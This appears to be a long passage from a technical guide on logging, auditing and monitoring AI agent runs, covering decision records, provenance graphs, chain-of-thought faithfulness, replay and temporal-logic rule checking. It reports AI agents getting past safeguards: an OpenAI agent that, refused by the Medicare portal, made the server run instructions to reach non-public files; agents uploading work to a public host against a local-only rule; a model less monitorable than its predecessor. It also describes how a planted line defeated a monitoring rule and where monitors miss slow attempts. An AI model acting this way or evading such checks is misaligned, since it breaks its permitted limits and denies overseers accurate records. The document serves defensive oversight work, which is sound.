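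These records identify the program, the file and the address, but they don't show what left the company. The helper received far more data than it sent, which fits a download of test data. But the 1.8 kB it sent is more than enough to hold a password, and the helper had just opened a settings file. A proxy that decrypts traffic could have saved the content. Without one, the responder has to check what the settings file contains and what the helper's code does.

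Once a team has made this join, it should store the result so that an investigator can go from e6 to the unlisted address without repeating the work. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents' security, stores each tool call with its process events, file changes and network activity.

### What system events leave out

The local record ends when the work moves to another machine. If the coordinator opens the change request through a remote server, the kernel on the coordinator's machine records an encrypted connection and some data, but the change itself appears only in the code host's log. AgentLoupe's labels are stored in the kernel of a single machine, so they don't reach the other machine either.

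Records can also be lost when containers are short-lived. A container is a packaged environment that shares its host's kernel, and a harness may delete it, along with its files and logs, seconds after the job ends. The recorder therefore has to send events off the machine as they happen, labeled with the identifiers of the container and the run. A recorder that only lists the running processes once a second can miss a program that runs for a fifth of a second.

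Some sandboxes are small virtual machines with their own kernels, so probes in the host's kernel do not detect system calls made inside them. Bühler and colleagues put their recorder inside the virtual machine for each run. They start it only after the environment is ready, so it doesn't record the installation of software the task needs. For a library update, the recorder would need to start earlier, because a package can run code during installation.

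When an agent uses a web browser, the kernel can record that the browser connected to a site, but not which button the agent pressed. The AI assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list would have produced much the same events on the local machine as one that only read the timetable. Monitoring a browsing agent requires a log of pages and clicks from the browser tool, and ideally the site's own record.

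Other events are recorded in full but still look ordinary. Bühler and colleagues describe a case OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which agents building a spreadsheet together had to use only local files. A fault kept them from reading each other's files, so they passed the spreadsheet through a public file-hosting service. At the operating-system level, this was an upload to a website, which many jobs are allowed to make.

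Fixed rules can catch some misuse without information about the task. In AgentSpy's security test, general rules about system calls flagged four of five categories of attack, with no false alarms in 50 runs. That result is encouraging, but it is compatible with a false alarm in about one run in 17. A rule could not have caught the spreadsheet upload from system events alone, because no system event contains the instruction to use local files only.

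## Recording decisions and reasons

System events can show which program contacted the unlisted address, and a trace can show which tool call started that program. Neither records what the coordinator had read beforehand, why it chose the library version that contained the program, or who allowed that version to go live. A team needs a record of decisions to answer these questions.

### What a decision tree can mean

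A log can record a language model's plans and options only if the model wrote them down. The model produces text one token at a time and has no "decision tree" like that of a conventional program, where the source code contains every condition and a log can show which branch ran.

A team can still use the transcript to rebuild a branching record of plans, attempts, retries, delegations and abandoned routes. For example, in a longer run of the library job, c-430, the web service uses version 4.2.0 of the library, and the engineer has asked for a version that fixes a security flaw. The package registry offers two, 4.2.7 and 5.0.1.

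```
Update the library (run c-430)
  Plan: find the versions that fix the flaw
  d1  Choose 5.0.1
        Tester, task-21: two tests fail
        Retry, task-22: the same two tests fail
        Abandoned: coordinator restores 4.2.0
  d2  Choose 4.2.7
        Tester, task-23: all tests pass
        Coordinator opens a change request
        d3  Deploy 4.2.7, after the engineer's approval
```

Most of this tree comes directly from the tool calls and their results, but some labels are interpretations. For example, the transcript contains two identical test requests, and someone has to decide whether the second was a retry. A simple rule is to call a request a retry if it repeats a failed one with the same arguments, and to call a branch abandoned if the agent undoes its changes or never uses its result.

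Some tools add material that the agent never produced in the original run. Wang and colleagues describe Watson, which infers an agent's possible reasoning from its inputs and outputs. They also describe AGDebugger, which lets a developer return to a checkpoint, edit a message and let the agents continue, creating a new branch that shows what they might have done. A team should store the inferred reasoning and the new branches separately from the history of the original run.

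### The decision record

A decision record states what the agent chose, on what inputs, under which rule and with whose approval. These are the records for two of the decisions in run c-430:

| Field | Who writes it | d2: choose a version | d3: deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options stated | Harness, from the model's text | 4.2.7; stay on 4.2.0 and report the failure | Deploy; do not deploy |
| Option taken | Harness, from the tool call | 4.2.7 | Deploy |
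| Inputs and their origin | Harness | Test output (tester, task-22); release notes (package registry, 10:04) | Change request; test output (tester, task-23) |
| Reason stated | Model | "Fixes the flaw and keeps the functions we use" | None |
| Rule and policy version | Policy component | Boundary version 14: may edit the version file | Boundary version 14: ask before deployment |
| Authorised by | Policy component | The rule itself | The engineer |
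| Human approval | Approval service | Not required | Engineer, 10:31, approved; hash of the version; evidence shown |
| Outcome | Harness or receiving system | Version file changed | Version live at 10:33, same hash |

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes one record per decision. It would list the policy clauses that produced the decision and link to the original request, the parent agent's record and the tool's record. With only the policy's version number, an auditor would have to guess which clause applied. If several agents discuss a decision, their objections belong in the record too. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) gives an example in which a security agent warns of a hidden prompt, and the record keeps dissenting views alongside the final recommendation.

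*ANASSA* (2026) lists what to record about the human approval: the approver's identity and role, the time, the decision, any change the approver made, the evidence they viewed and the revision of the plan that the approval covers. Recording the evidence matters because an engineer who saw only "all tests pass" made a different judgement from one who also saw a connection to an unlisted address.

As with other detailed records, a team can limit records of decisions and reasons to high-ranked actions, but it should also include the choices that lead to those actions. For example, editing a version number ranks low by itself, but it determines what the company later deploys.

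### Keeping authorisation out of the model's hands

The model shouldn't write the authorisation fields. A hidden prompt could make it write that the engineer had approved a deployment, and even without an attack it could mistake an ordinary message for approval. Infosecurity Magazine argues that a policy layer should make and record the decision, so that an auditor can check it independently of the model's reasoning. This layer can be an ordinary program that receives each proposed tool call, compares it with the authority boundary, and logs its decision before the call runs, so the agent needs no write access to the log.

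But if the agent can deploy without the program's consent, the log will have no effect on what it does. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, therefore make the approval record a condition of the action. Applied to the library job, their design would work like this:

1. A transaction manager fixes the policy version at the start.
2. The engineer reviews a saved bundle of evidence, such as the code changes and test output.
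3. The system adds the engineer's decision to a ledger, with a hash of the exact version under review.
4. A separate program, the adapter, holds the only credential for deployment. It deploys only if the ledger entry matches the version, the policy and the steps that the run actually took.

If the coordinator changed a line of code after the approval, the hash would no longer match and the adapter would block the deployment. A log entry reading only "Alice approved" could not support this check because it wouldn't identify what she approved. When the system reuses an earlier approval for an equivalent case, it writes a new entry that points to the old one.

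Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design only by reconstructing its records from 271,035 public traces of code review, translation and writing assistance. They did not compare it with an approval system in actual use. They acknowledge that coding agents can often access the user's credentials while running, which lets them bypass the adapter.

An approval record can accurately state the human's decision and still not match what the workflow did. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) replayed public workflows from n8n, a tool for automating tasks, with the same content but opposite human decisions. Four of the 59 comparable workflows carried out the action after a rejection. Three of them never checked the answer, and the fourth followed its rejection branch but wrote the status "Approved", so an audit of that field would show an approval nobody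 had given.

The researchers also found that CrewAI left 336 of 672 approved actions undone because it saved the approval but did not reschedule the paused step. These runs repeated 42 proposals under conditions that included the fault, so half is not the failure rate to expect in ordinary use. In a banking test with another framework, Agno, the approval for a transfer required that a reserve remain in the account. Another payment then reduced the balance, but the transfer still went ahead in all four such runs.

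An approval record needs to include any conditions attached to the approval, and the system that carried out the action should supply the outcome. Signing the record makes it harder to alter or deny later, but *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* cautions that a signed approval does not establish that the action was actually authorised. For example, the signer may have had no right to approve deployments.

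### Linking an action to what prompted it

The provenance graphs that investigators build from system events connect processes and files. A graph for decisions also needs the documents, results and messages that the model read. The web standards body W3C has a provenance model, PROV, with three classes that suit this purpose. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) describes them as entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or software responsible). For the choice of 4.2.7, the main links would be:

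```
Release notes for 4.2.7      -- used by -->    model call m6
Test output from task-22     -- used by -->    model call m6
Model call m6                -- generated -->  command with "4.2.7"
Command with "4.2.7"         -- used by -->    shell tool call
Shell tool call              -- generated -->  new version file
New version file             -- used by -->    deployment
```

An investigator who starts at the deployment and follows the arrows backwards reaches the release notes and the failed tests.

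A harness can record these links during the run, or software can rebuild some of them later from a plain log. *AgentTrails*, a prototype by Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), first extracts identifying strings from each tool's output, such as filenames, web addresses and record numbers. It adds a firm link when a later call's arguments contain one of these strings. Weaker matches, such as shared search terms, become candidate links. A language model may then propose changes to the graph, and the software accepts only those that fit the order of events and the graph's format. The three kinds of link stay distinct, so an auditor can set aside the model's suggestions. Wu and colleagues have marked the 234 correct links in ten traces by hand but have not yet published accuracy figures.

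Even an exact match may not show which source the model relied on, because a string like "4.2.7" might appear in the release notes, the registry's list and the engineer's message. The harness has a similar problem. Each prompt contains the conversation so far, so a model call counts as using everything in it, whether or not it affected the choice.

One way to narrow down where a tool argument came from is to ask the agent. *Agent-Sentry*, a defence against hidden prompts by Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), makes the agent name the source of every tool argument and say whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The researchers do not fully trust these answers on their own because they are self-reported.

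In their survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend labelling each link by its origin. A link is "instrumented" if the runtime recorded it, "inferred" if a person or model later judged that it existed, and "declared" if the agent itself reported it. Declared links are the weakest kind. The survey also separates influence from support. A false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it, and a graph with only one kind of arrow would hide the difference.

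*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that finds the source of an agent's action in response to an auditor's question. One action can have several sources, so the relevant source depends on what the auditor asks. When an airline's agent cancels a booking, for example, the reason for the cancellation comes from the airline's policy, while the booking number comes from the customer.

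One system gives three small language models the history of an agent's run and a choice between the agent's real action and an alternative that leaves out the part in question. It measures how sensitive each model's choice is to each step in the history, giving more weight to text related to the auditor's question. If all three models rank the same step first, the system reports that step. Otherwise, another language model chooses among the leading candidates. The system doesn't need access to the model that took the action.

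Liu and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 1,396 questions about simulated runs and evaluated the complete system on 1,041 of them. The system identified the right source step 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best general-purpose model they tried, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It found exactly the right set of intermediate steps only about 30% of the time. Because it gets more than a third of the sources wrong, an auditor can use it to decide where to look first but still has to read the steps. The researchers also stress that it traces the visible history, not the causes inside the acting model.

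### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought may be the only place where the coordinator states why it gave up on 5.0.1. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has said that monitoring this text helped researchers reduce misbehaviour in their models. An agent's writing during a run can also reveal more than its final report. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with planted code, agents expressed awareness of a risk far more often during their runs than in their reports.

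Stated reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. It is unfaithful if it includes something that wasn't part of the real reasoning or omits something that caused the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) contains a prompt warning models against both.

To test for omissions in a model's reasoning, researchers can add a hint to a question and, if the model switches to the hinted answer, check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models acknowledged their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time. A log of such reasoning would usually leave out an input that had changed the answer.

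Other tests alter the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If a serious mistake in one step doesn't change the answer, the model probably didn't depend on that step. The paper also cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models, though that study used only one type of hint.

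A team can also test a stated reason directly. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factor that the model called decisive in its reasoning and checking whether its behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. If the coordinator wrote that it had rejected 5.0.1 because two tests failed, a team could give it the same prompt but with both tests passing. If it rejected 5.0.1 again, the failed tests were probably not the whole reason.

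*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that a measure of unfaithfulness for the final answer rose with the model's uncertainty about that answer in every model and dataset. Rank correlations ran from 0.330 to 0.796, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means an identical ranking. Unfaithfulness across the whole chain of reasoning had no clear relationship with uncertainty, and neither measure of unfaithfulness had a consistent relationship with correctness. A successful update is therefore no evidence that the coordinator gave its real reasons, and its stated reasons may be least reliable for close choices, the ones an auditor is most likely to question.

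Reasoning may also become less informative as models change. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a reader is less able to detect its behaviour from its reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to the model's system card, as quoted by The Stack, monitorability was "significantly lower" at most output lengths.

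OpenAI adds that its concern about evasion comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. It still concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts fear other companies will extend Astra's architecture until people can't read a model's reasoning steps at all.

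Outside users of a model often receive only a summary of its reasoning. A summary may omit the sentence an investigator needs, so whoever keeps the log should record whether it contains the original text or a summary.

Written reasoning should be recorded as the model's own account, which *From Agent Traces to Trust* classes as declared evidence. An investigator can use it as a lead and check it against other records. For example, if the coordinator wrote that it had read the release notes, the harness's records can show whether it fetched them.

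### Replaying a run

Running the job again may not reproduce the coordinator's choice. The registry may have added version 4.2.8 since the original run, or the supplier may have changed the model. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that even the same hosted model can give different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, the setting that makes its choice of tokens least random. Rounding in computer arithmetic depends on the order of the operations, and that order can depend on how many requests the server processes together. One different token can change a tool call, and the call's result then changes every later prompt.

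*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) presents a more optimistic view, citing research in which over 98% of tokens matched when the sampling settings stayed fixed. For an agent, however, the few tokens that differ may include an important detail, such as the version number.

To make replay useful, the harness has to save every model output and tool result during the original run. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) adds the configuration:

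- the model and the service that ran it
- the prompt and tool definitions
- the code that interprets the model's output
- the rule for stopping
- the state of the environment
- the sampling settings requested and those actually sent

A seed, the number that starts a random process, is worth saving too, but it does not guarantee the same output.

With this material, a team can play back the recorded outputs without calling the model, which shows what the harness received and did. The team can also rerun part of the job live. *Chronicle*, by Chawla and Koul (2026), supplies some steps from the record and executes the others with new code, so developers can check whether a correction prevents an old failure. In a test on six recorded failures, full playback gave identical results 20 times in a row. In all six cases, the partial replays failed with the faulty code and passed with the corrected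 code. The models were simulated, so the test provides little evidence about how a live model would behave.

A live agent may request something that the original run never did, such as the release notes for a third version, so the replay needs a rule for calls that have no recorded answer. It must also block the agent from the real code host and deployment system, or the agent could release the library a second time.

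Repeated live replays can show whether an input affected a choice. Suppose a team restores run c-430 to the point just before d2 and lets the model continue 20 times, and it chooses 4.2.7 18 times. The team then removes the release notes and repeats the test, and the model chooses 4.2.7 only seven times. The notes probably influence this model's choice in this situation, though the test can't prove that they decided the original run. The test also works only while the supplier still offers the same model. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, therefore doesn't guarantee exact replay of hosted models, and it treats running a prompt again a month later as a new experiment.

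## Checking the record against protocols and rules

To find a violation in a record, somebody has to compare the record with what should have happened. A program can do much of this comparison for messages and tool calls. Sander and colleagues define a protocol as a set of rules for the format, sequence and meaning of messages, so a program can use the protocol's specification to check whether a message is well formed and whether it may come at that point in the exchange. The task's authority boundary, which is not part of the protocol, determines whether the agent may take the action at all.

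### Three levels of compliance

Three requests from the library job show the difference:

| Request | Well formed? | Allowed at this point? | Within the authority boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coordinator sends the tester a message without an identifier | No | Not checked | Not checked |
| The coordinator sends another message on task-7 after the tester has completed it | Yes | No | Not checked |
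| The coordinator asks the code host to open a second change request in the same run | Yes | Yes | No |

The second change request has the right tool name and valid arguments. MCP doesn't limit how often a client may call a tool, so the server opens the change request and returns a normal result. The boundary allows only one change request per run, but the record contains no error. A program can find the violation only if it has the boundary and has kept track of earlier calls.

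Protocol toolkits already do some of the format checks. The A2A toolkit for Go, documented on pkg.go.dev, has separate errors for a response that doesn't conform to the specification and for a protocol version that the agent doesn't support. Most format errors probably come from mismatched software rather than attacks, but they are still worth counting because a recorder that can't parse a message can't check its order or authority.

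### Checking order with a state machine

A state machine is a list of the states something can be in and the changes it can make between them. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines the states of an A2A task, and Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists four of them as terminal, or final. The main changes are:

| State | Kind | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | In progress | Working, rejected |
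| Working | In progress | Input required, completed, failed, canceled, rejected |
| Input required | Interrupted | Working, failed |
| Completed, failed, canceled, rejected | Final | Nothing |

A Rust implementation documented on docs.rs treats a pause for authorisation, like a pause for input, as a state in which the agent waits for the client.

The checker stores the latest state of each task. When a new status arrives, it stores the new state if the table permits the change and raises an alert if not. Task-7 goes from submitted to working to completed, so it passes. If a later record showed task-7 as working again, the checker would raise an alert.

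If a status update goes missing, task-7 might appear to go straight from submitted to completed. The table doesn't list that change, but it does allow submitted to working and working to completed, so a record is probably missing. No permitted path leads from completed back to working, so if that change appears, the records are out of order, someone has reused the identifier, or the server has broken the protocol.

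Google Cloud's definitions specify which states are final. The other changes in the table come from a diagram in the developer guide *A2A Streaming and Async Tasks for Long-Running Agent Workflows*, which notes that naming varies slightly between implementations. A checker should therefore treat a departure from the diagram as a warning and a change out of a final state as an error. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, version 1.0 renamed `completed` to `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED` and added the rejected and authorisation-required states, so the checker also needs to recognise both old and new names.

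When the other agent belongs to another company, these states are most of what a client can check. A2A treats that agent as opaque, so the client receives its card, a task identifier and the states, but can't see its tools or plans. A "completed" state therefore means that the other agent has reported finishing the task, and the state alone doesn't confirm that it did.

MCP also used to have a fixed session sequence. In the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025), the client had to begin with an `initialize` request with its protocol version and capabilities. The server replied with its own, the client sent an `initialized` notification, and normal operation began. A checker could flag any tool call that came before these steps.

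The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed the handshake and the session identifier. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so a client can call a tool straight away. A checker written for the old sequence would flag every normal exchange under the new revision, so it has to read the version before applying rules about message order.

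The change also makes it harder to group the calls from one run. The old session identifier tied the client to one instance of the server, but now any instance can handle any request, as an example on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog shows. The calls may end up in several logs, so an analyst has to join them by trace or run identifier.

Some rules about order remain. A server that needs to remember something between calls now issues a handle, which the client passes back as an ordinary argument. A checker can therefore flag a handle that the server never issued. A server can also return a result marked `input_required`, after which the client repeats its request with the missing answers. A request that includes such answers without an earlier `input_required` result calling for them is out of order.

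### Rules about what came before

Neither protocol requires an approval before a deployment, so the operator has to write that rule. Runtime verification is the practice of checking a system's record against such rules, written in a formal language that a general-purpose program can evaluate. In past-time temporal logic, a notation for statements about earlier events, the rule "no deployment unless an approval came earlier in the same task" looks like this:

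```
□ ∀r ∀v ( deploy(r, v) → ◆ approve(r, v) )
```

Here *r* is the run that carries out the task and *v* is the hash of the version. The symbol □ means "at every point in the record", ∀ means "for every", the arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be too", and ◆ means "now or at some earlier point". So whenever a run deploys a version, somebody must already have approved that version in that run.

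Suppose that in run c-430, after version 4.2.7 went live, the coordinator changed a line of code and deployed again. The hashes are shortened here:

| Event | Time | What happened | Approved so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:28 | Coordinator opens a change request for a3f1 | Nothing | Holds, no deployment |
| 2 | 10:31 | Engineer approves a3f1 | a3f1 | Holds, no deployment |
| 3 | 10:33 | a3f1 goes live | a3f1 | Holds, a3f1 has approval |
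| 4 | 10:47 | Coordinator changes a line, producing 77c0 | a3f1 | Holds, no deployment |
| 5 | 10:49 | 77c0 goes live | a3f1 | Broken, nobody approved 77c0 |

The monitor only needs to keep the "approved so far" column and update it at each event, without rereading the record. This works because "approved at some point up to event *i*" is true if event *i* is the approval or if the statement was already true at event *i* − 1.

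Leaving *v* out of the rule would change the result. Event 5 would pass, because somebody had approved something in the same run.

The rule also ignores withdrawn approvals, because ◆ stays true once an approval has occurred. The operator "since" solves this by requiring that nobody has withdrawn the approval since the engineer gave it. Approvals can also have a time limit. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that an agent may export data only with consent less than 24 hours old. The rule passed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export at 48 hours.

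Rules about the future are harder to enforce. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gives the example of a rule that every file an agent opens must eventually be closed. Nobody can show that an agent has broken this rule until the run ends, because the agent could still close the file. *MENTOR* (2026) works around this by requiring the agent to make a final call named `done`, which the system blocks while any obligation is outstanding.

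Basic past-time logic also can't express arithmetic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that a limit on the rate of false positives over a rolling window must be written in a language that supports counting. The same applies to a rule such as "no more than 5% of tool calls may fail in an hour".

### What rule-checking systems have achieved

Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing program that checks temporal rules, without running any agents. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action: destroying data, switching off protection, making a payment, sending data out, or changing a device or setting.

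The rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo, a test set for hidden prompts. They also flagged 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, each a chain of steps that look harmless individually. However, they flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%). The researchers consider this false-alarm rate acceptable for choosing runs for human review but too high for blocking actions.

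These results reveal little about rules on the order of events, because the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals. AgentDojo gives each agent a single user message, so the user has no chance to approve anything. "Payment without approval" therefore means the same as "payment", and a list of risky tool names would have worked as well. In 52.5% of 1,980 recordings from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything. A team that wants to use approval rules needs a workflow in which people can give approval and a field to record it.

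A narrower rule used the run's history, flagging a bank transfer only if the recipient had never appeared in earlier account data. Compared with flagging every transfer, this cut false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless banking runs, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The comparison included only 25 harmless runs, so the false alarm rates are rough. Across 700 harmless banking runs with many models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms.

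The researchers then attacked their own rule by planting a line in the agent's input that looked like account data and named the attacker. This made 94% of the flagged transfers pass. They fixed this by trusting a recipient only if one of the agent's lookups had returned it. The planted line then stopped working, and neither detection nor false alarms changed. An attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still get past the rule.

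To support such rules, Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event:

- the time, actor and session
- the tool, action, object and recipient
- the source of the data and whether it comes from a trusted domain
- the approval's identifier
- the state before and after the action

None of the three attack test sets they examined recorded real clock times or the states.

Agent-C, by contrast, enforces rules while the agent runs. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its rule language, which has terms such as `Before` and `After`. One rule lets the agent open an order only after it has successfully looked up the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C translates the rules and the calls so far into logic, then uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, to check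 whether any continuation could still comply. If none could, Agent-C rejects the proposed call and has the model generate another.

The researchers compared it with AgentSpec, another rule system, and DynaGuard, a language model that judges compliance with policies written in English. These are the results with the model Qwen3-32B. The percentages cover 115 ordinary retail tasks from τ-bench, and the times are averages over retail and airline tasks.

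| Safeguard | Followed the policy | Completed the task within the policy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 333 s |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 494 s |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 409 s |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 480 s |

Agent-C's perfect score for following the policy is unsurprising, because it rejects any call that breaks its rules, and the researchers wrote those rules from the same policy. The completion rate is more informative because it shows that the rules did not simply stop the agent from working, although the agent still failed almost half the tasks. Agent-C increased the running time by 44%. The table has no direct measure of false alarms, but DynaGuard's low completion rate suggests that it often blocked calls the tasks needed.

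Writing the rules may be easier than it appears. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into Agent-C's language, and with the smaller Qwen3-8B, the results matched those of the handwritten rules. However, they translated only one policy, which was clearly written.

The response to a violation also affects how well agents follow procedures. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve workflow patterns made of simple arithmetic tools. In one setting, their system blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but allowed the call if the agent repeated it. Five of the seven models followed the procedures better in this setting than without enforcement. A stricter setting, which ended the run after repeated violations of one rule, gave the worst results for four models because they lost the chance to recover. Ending the run may still be right when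 another violation could cause serious harm, a risk that the arithmetic tools did not pose.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines began with routine access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. When the portal blocked its access to certain information, the agent found another way in and reached files that were not public. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI later told the government the model had made the server run instructions sent through the public reporting interface, without an account or password.

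The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. OpenAI discovered the activity in mid-August, while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government's investigation will also examine why its own systems failed to detect the breach.

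The case is a good test for the rule "refused, then tried another way", the pattern that Chetan Arora called a red flag. A formal version raises an alert when all four of these conditions are true:

```
attempt(r, s, q)                 run r tries service s by route q
◆[0, 1 hour] refused(r, s, p)    s refused r by route p in the past hour
p ≠ q                            the two routes differ
¬◆ grant(r, s, q)                nobody has allowed r to use route q
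```

The symbol ¬ means "not". The rule needs six fields, and each can be wrong or incomplete:

| Field | What it contributes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Links the refusal to the later attempt | A sub-agent makes the attempt under its own identifier |
| Service | Shows that both requests had the same target | One service uses several addresses |
| Route | Shows that the agent changed its approach | The record contains the address but not the content of the request |
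| Outcome | Identifies the refusal | The refusal is a web page sent with the success code 200 |
| Time | Puts the events in order and within the hour | The agent waits longer than an hour |
| Permission | Excludes routes the agent may use | The authority boundary doesn't mention the route |

The route field would have been especially important in June. If the portal refused an ordinary request and the agent then sent its instructions through the same public interface, a rule that compared only addresses would not have detected a second route. Arora told The Indian Express that current monitors are likely to miss slow, persistent attempts. A longer time window would catch more of these attempts, but it would also flag more coincidences.

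Many harmless retries have the same pattern:

- A login token expires, the service refuses the request, and the agent tries again with a new token.
- A website refuses an automated download, and the agent switches to the API that the site offers for that purpose.
- The harness denies a shell command that would edit a file, and the agent uses the editing tool instead.
- A package registry refuses the tester because of too many requests, and the tester uses the registry's official mirror.

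The permission condition removes these alerts if the boundary covers the second route, but a boundary can fall out of date. After the breach, for example, an Australian minister asked for the portal's data to move to data.gov.au, the government's open data site. An agent that the portal refused could then properly download the same figures from data.gov.au. The monitor would raise a false alarm if it treated both sites as one service and the boundary didn't mention data.gov.au.

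The rule should also distinguish refusals from other failures. When a response breaks off partway, MCP requires the client to send the request again with a new identifier. A monitor that treated every failure as a refusal and every new identifier as a new route would flag ordinary network trouble.

With suitable records, this rule might have alerted OpenAI on 18 June instead of in mid-August. It could not have shortened the remaining delay of almost four weeks, because OpenAI already knew about the access by then.

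### Harm in ordinary language

Rules about events don't capture what a sentence means. Suppose a hidden prompt leads the coordinator to ask the tester to run the tests and include the contents of `config/test.env` in its reply. The message is well formed and comes at the right point in the exchange, so it looks like any other test request unless a rule covers its content.

Rules alone can miss many cases where the harm lies in what the text means. Kekatos and colleagues estimate that about 29% of the STAC cases are of this kind. They also tested their general rules on R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records. Most of the unsafe records in it involve content such as misinformation, unsafe advice or leaks of private information. The rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records, along with 16.3% of the safe ones.

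A language model can label the text so that rules can act on the labels. *MENTOR* uses a "labeler" model this way for tasks and tool outputs written in natural language. *SoK* describes a similar system, TemporalGuard, which turns a conversation's messages into true-or-false statements and checks them against past-time rules. In the library job, the model could label the coordinator's message "asks for secrets", and a rule could then forbid the tester from sending file contents in reply.

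The combined check is only as reliable as its labels. If the model misses one in ten requests for secrets, a rule that depends on that label will miss them too. The model also has to read text that an attacker may have written, and the attacker could hide a prompt in it to manipulate the model. Even simple keyword labelling makes mistakes. Kekatos and colleagues at first treated the letters "ack" as a sign of approval, so their labelling also matched the names of unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack.

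A team should therefore use the model only for questions about meaning. It should take approvals, recipients and version hashes from the systems that hold them, and store each label with the text and the model version so that a person can check it later. The Agent-C experiments support this division. With DynaGuard as the judge, agents tried to open customers' orders before confirming who the customers were, although the policy forbade it. DynaGuard is a small model and a stronger one would probably do better, but a program can check the order of recorded events without a model.

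## Raising alerts and acting on them

A check on last month's records can find a violation but can't stop it. Live monitoring runs the same checks while the agents are still working, but it has little time. In the library job, the helper program was connected to the unlisted address for 69 seconds.

### From event to stop

A live monitor works in six steps: collect, filter, score, alert, decide and stop. In the library job, the recorder in the tester's sandbox would send each system event to the monitor as it happened. The tester's span would arrive too late to help. A filter would drop routine events, such as connections to the code host. A scoring program would compare the rest with the authority boundary and find that the helper's connection needed permission. The monitor would then raise an alert, a person or program would decide what to do, and the sandbox would carry out the decision.

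If everything up to the alert took five seconds, a program could cut the sandbox's network with a minute to spare. An engineer who opened the alert ten minutes later would be too late to cut the connection but could still refuse the deployment. It therefore makes sense to let programs take quick, reversible steps, such as cutting a connection or holding a deployment, and to leave other decisions to people. Five seconds is still too long to protect a password, which could leave in the first packet, so only a block on unlisted addresses would keep it in the sandbox.

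The alert should contain enough for the engineer to decide without searching several systems. Had the monitor been running live, its alert might have looked like this:

```
Severity:    high (connection without permission, run still active)
Run:         t-977 (tester), started by c-412 (coordinator)
Owner:       the engineer who owns the service
Event:       14:01:25  helper from the new library version
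             connected to files.example.net
Rule:        boundary version 12, "ask first: other addresses"
Just before: the same program opened config/test.env
Done so far: 14:01:30  sandbox network cut, deployment held
Decide by:   14:31; the run stays paused until then
```

If the helper opened forty more connections, the monitor should add them to this alert and not send forty new ones.

The filter keeps the cost down, but later steps can't examine what it drops. Anthropic used a filter to search its old transcripts for cases like four earlier incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four incidents again and no others as serious, but it would have missed any case whose transcript lacked those signs.

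### Rules, statistics and models

A monitor can score events with fixed rules, with statistics about past behaviour, or with a language model that reads the record.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Violations that somebody foresaw, such as a connection outside the permitted list | Harm that nobody wrote a rule for; harm in the meaning of a text | Little computing; staff time to write rules and keep them current |
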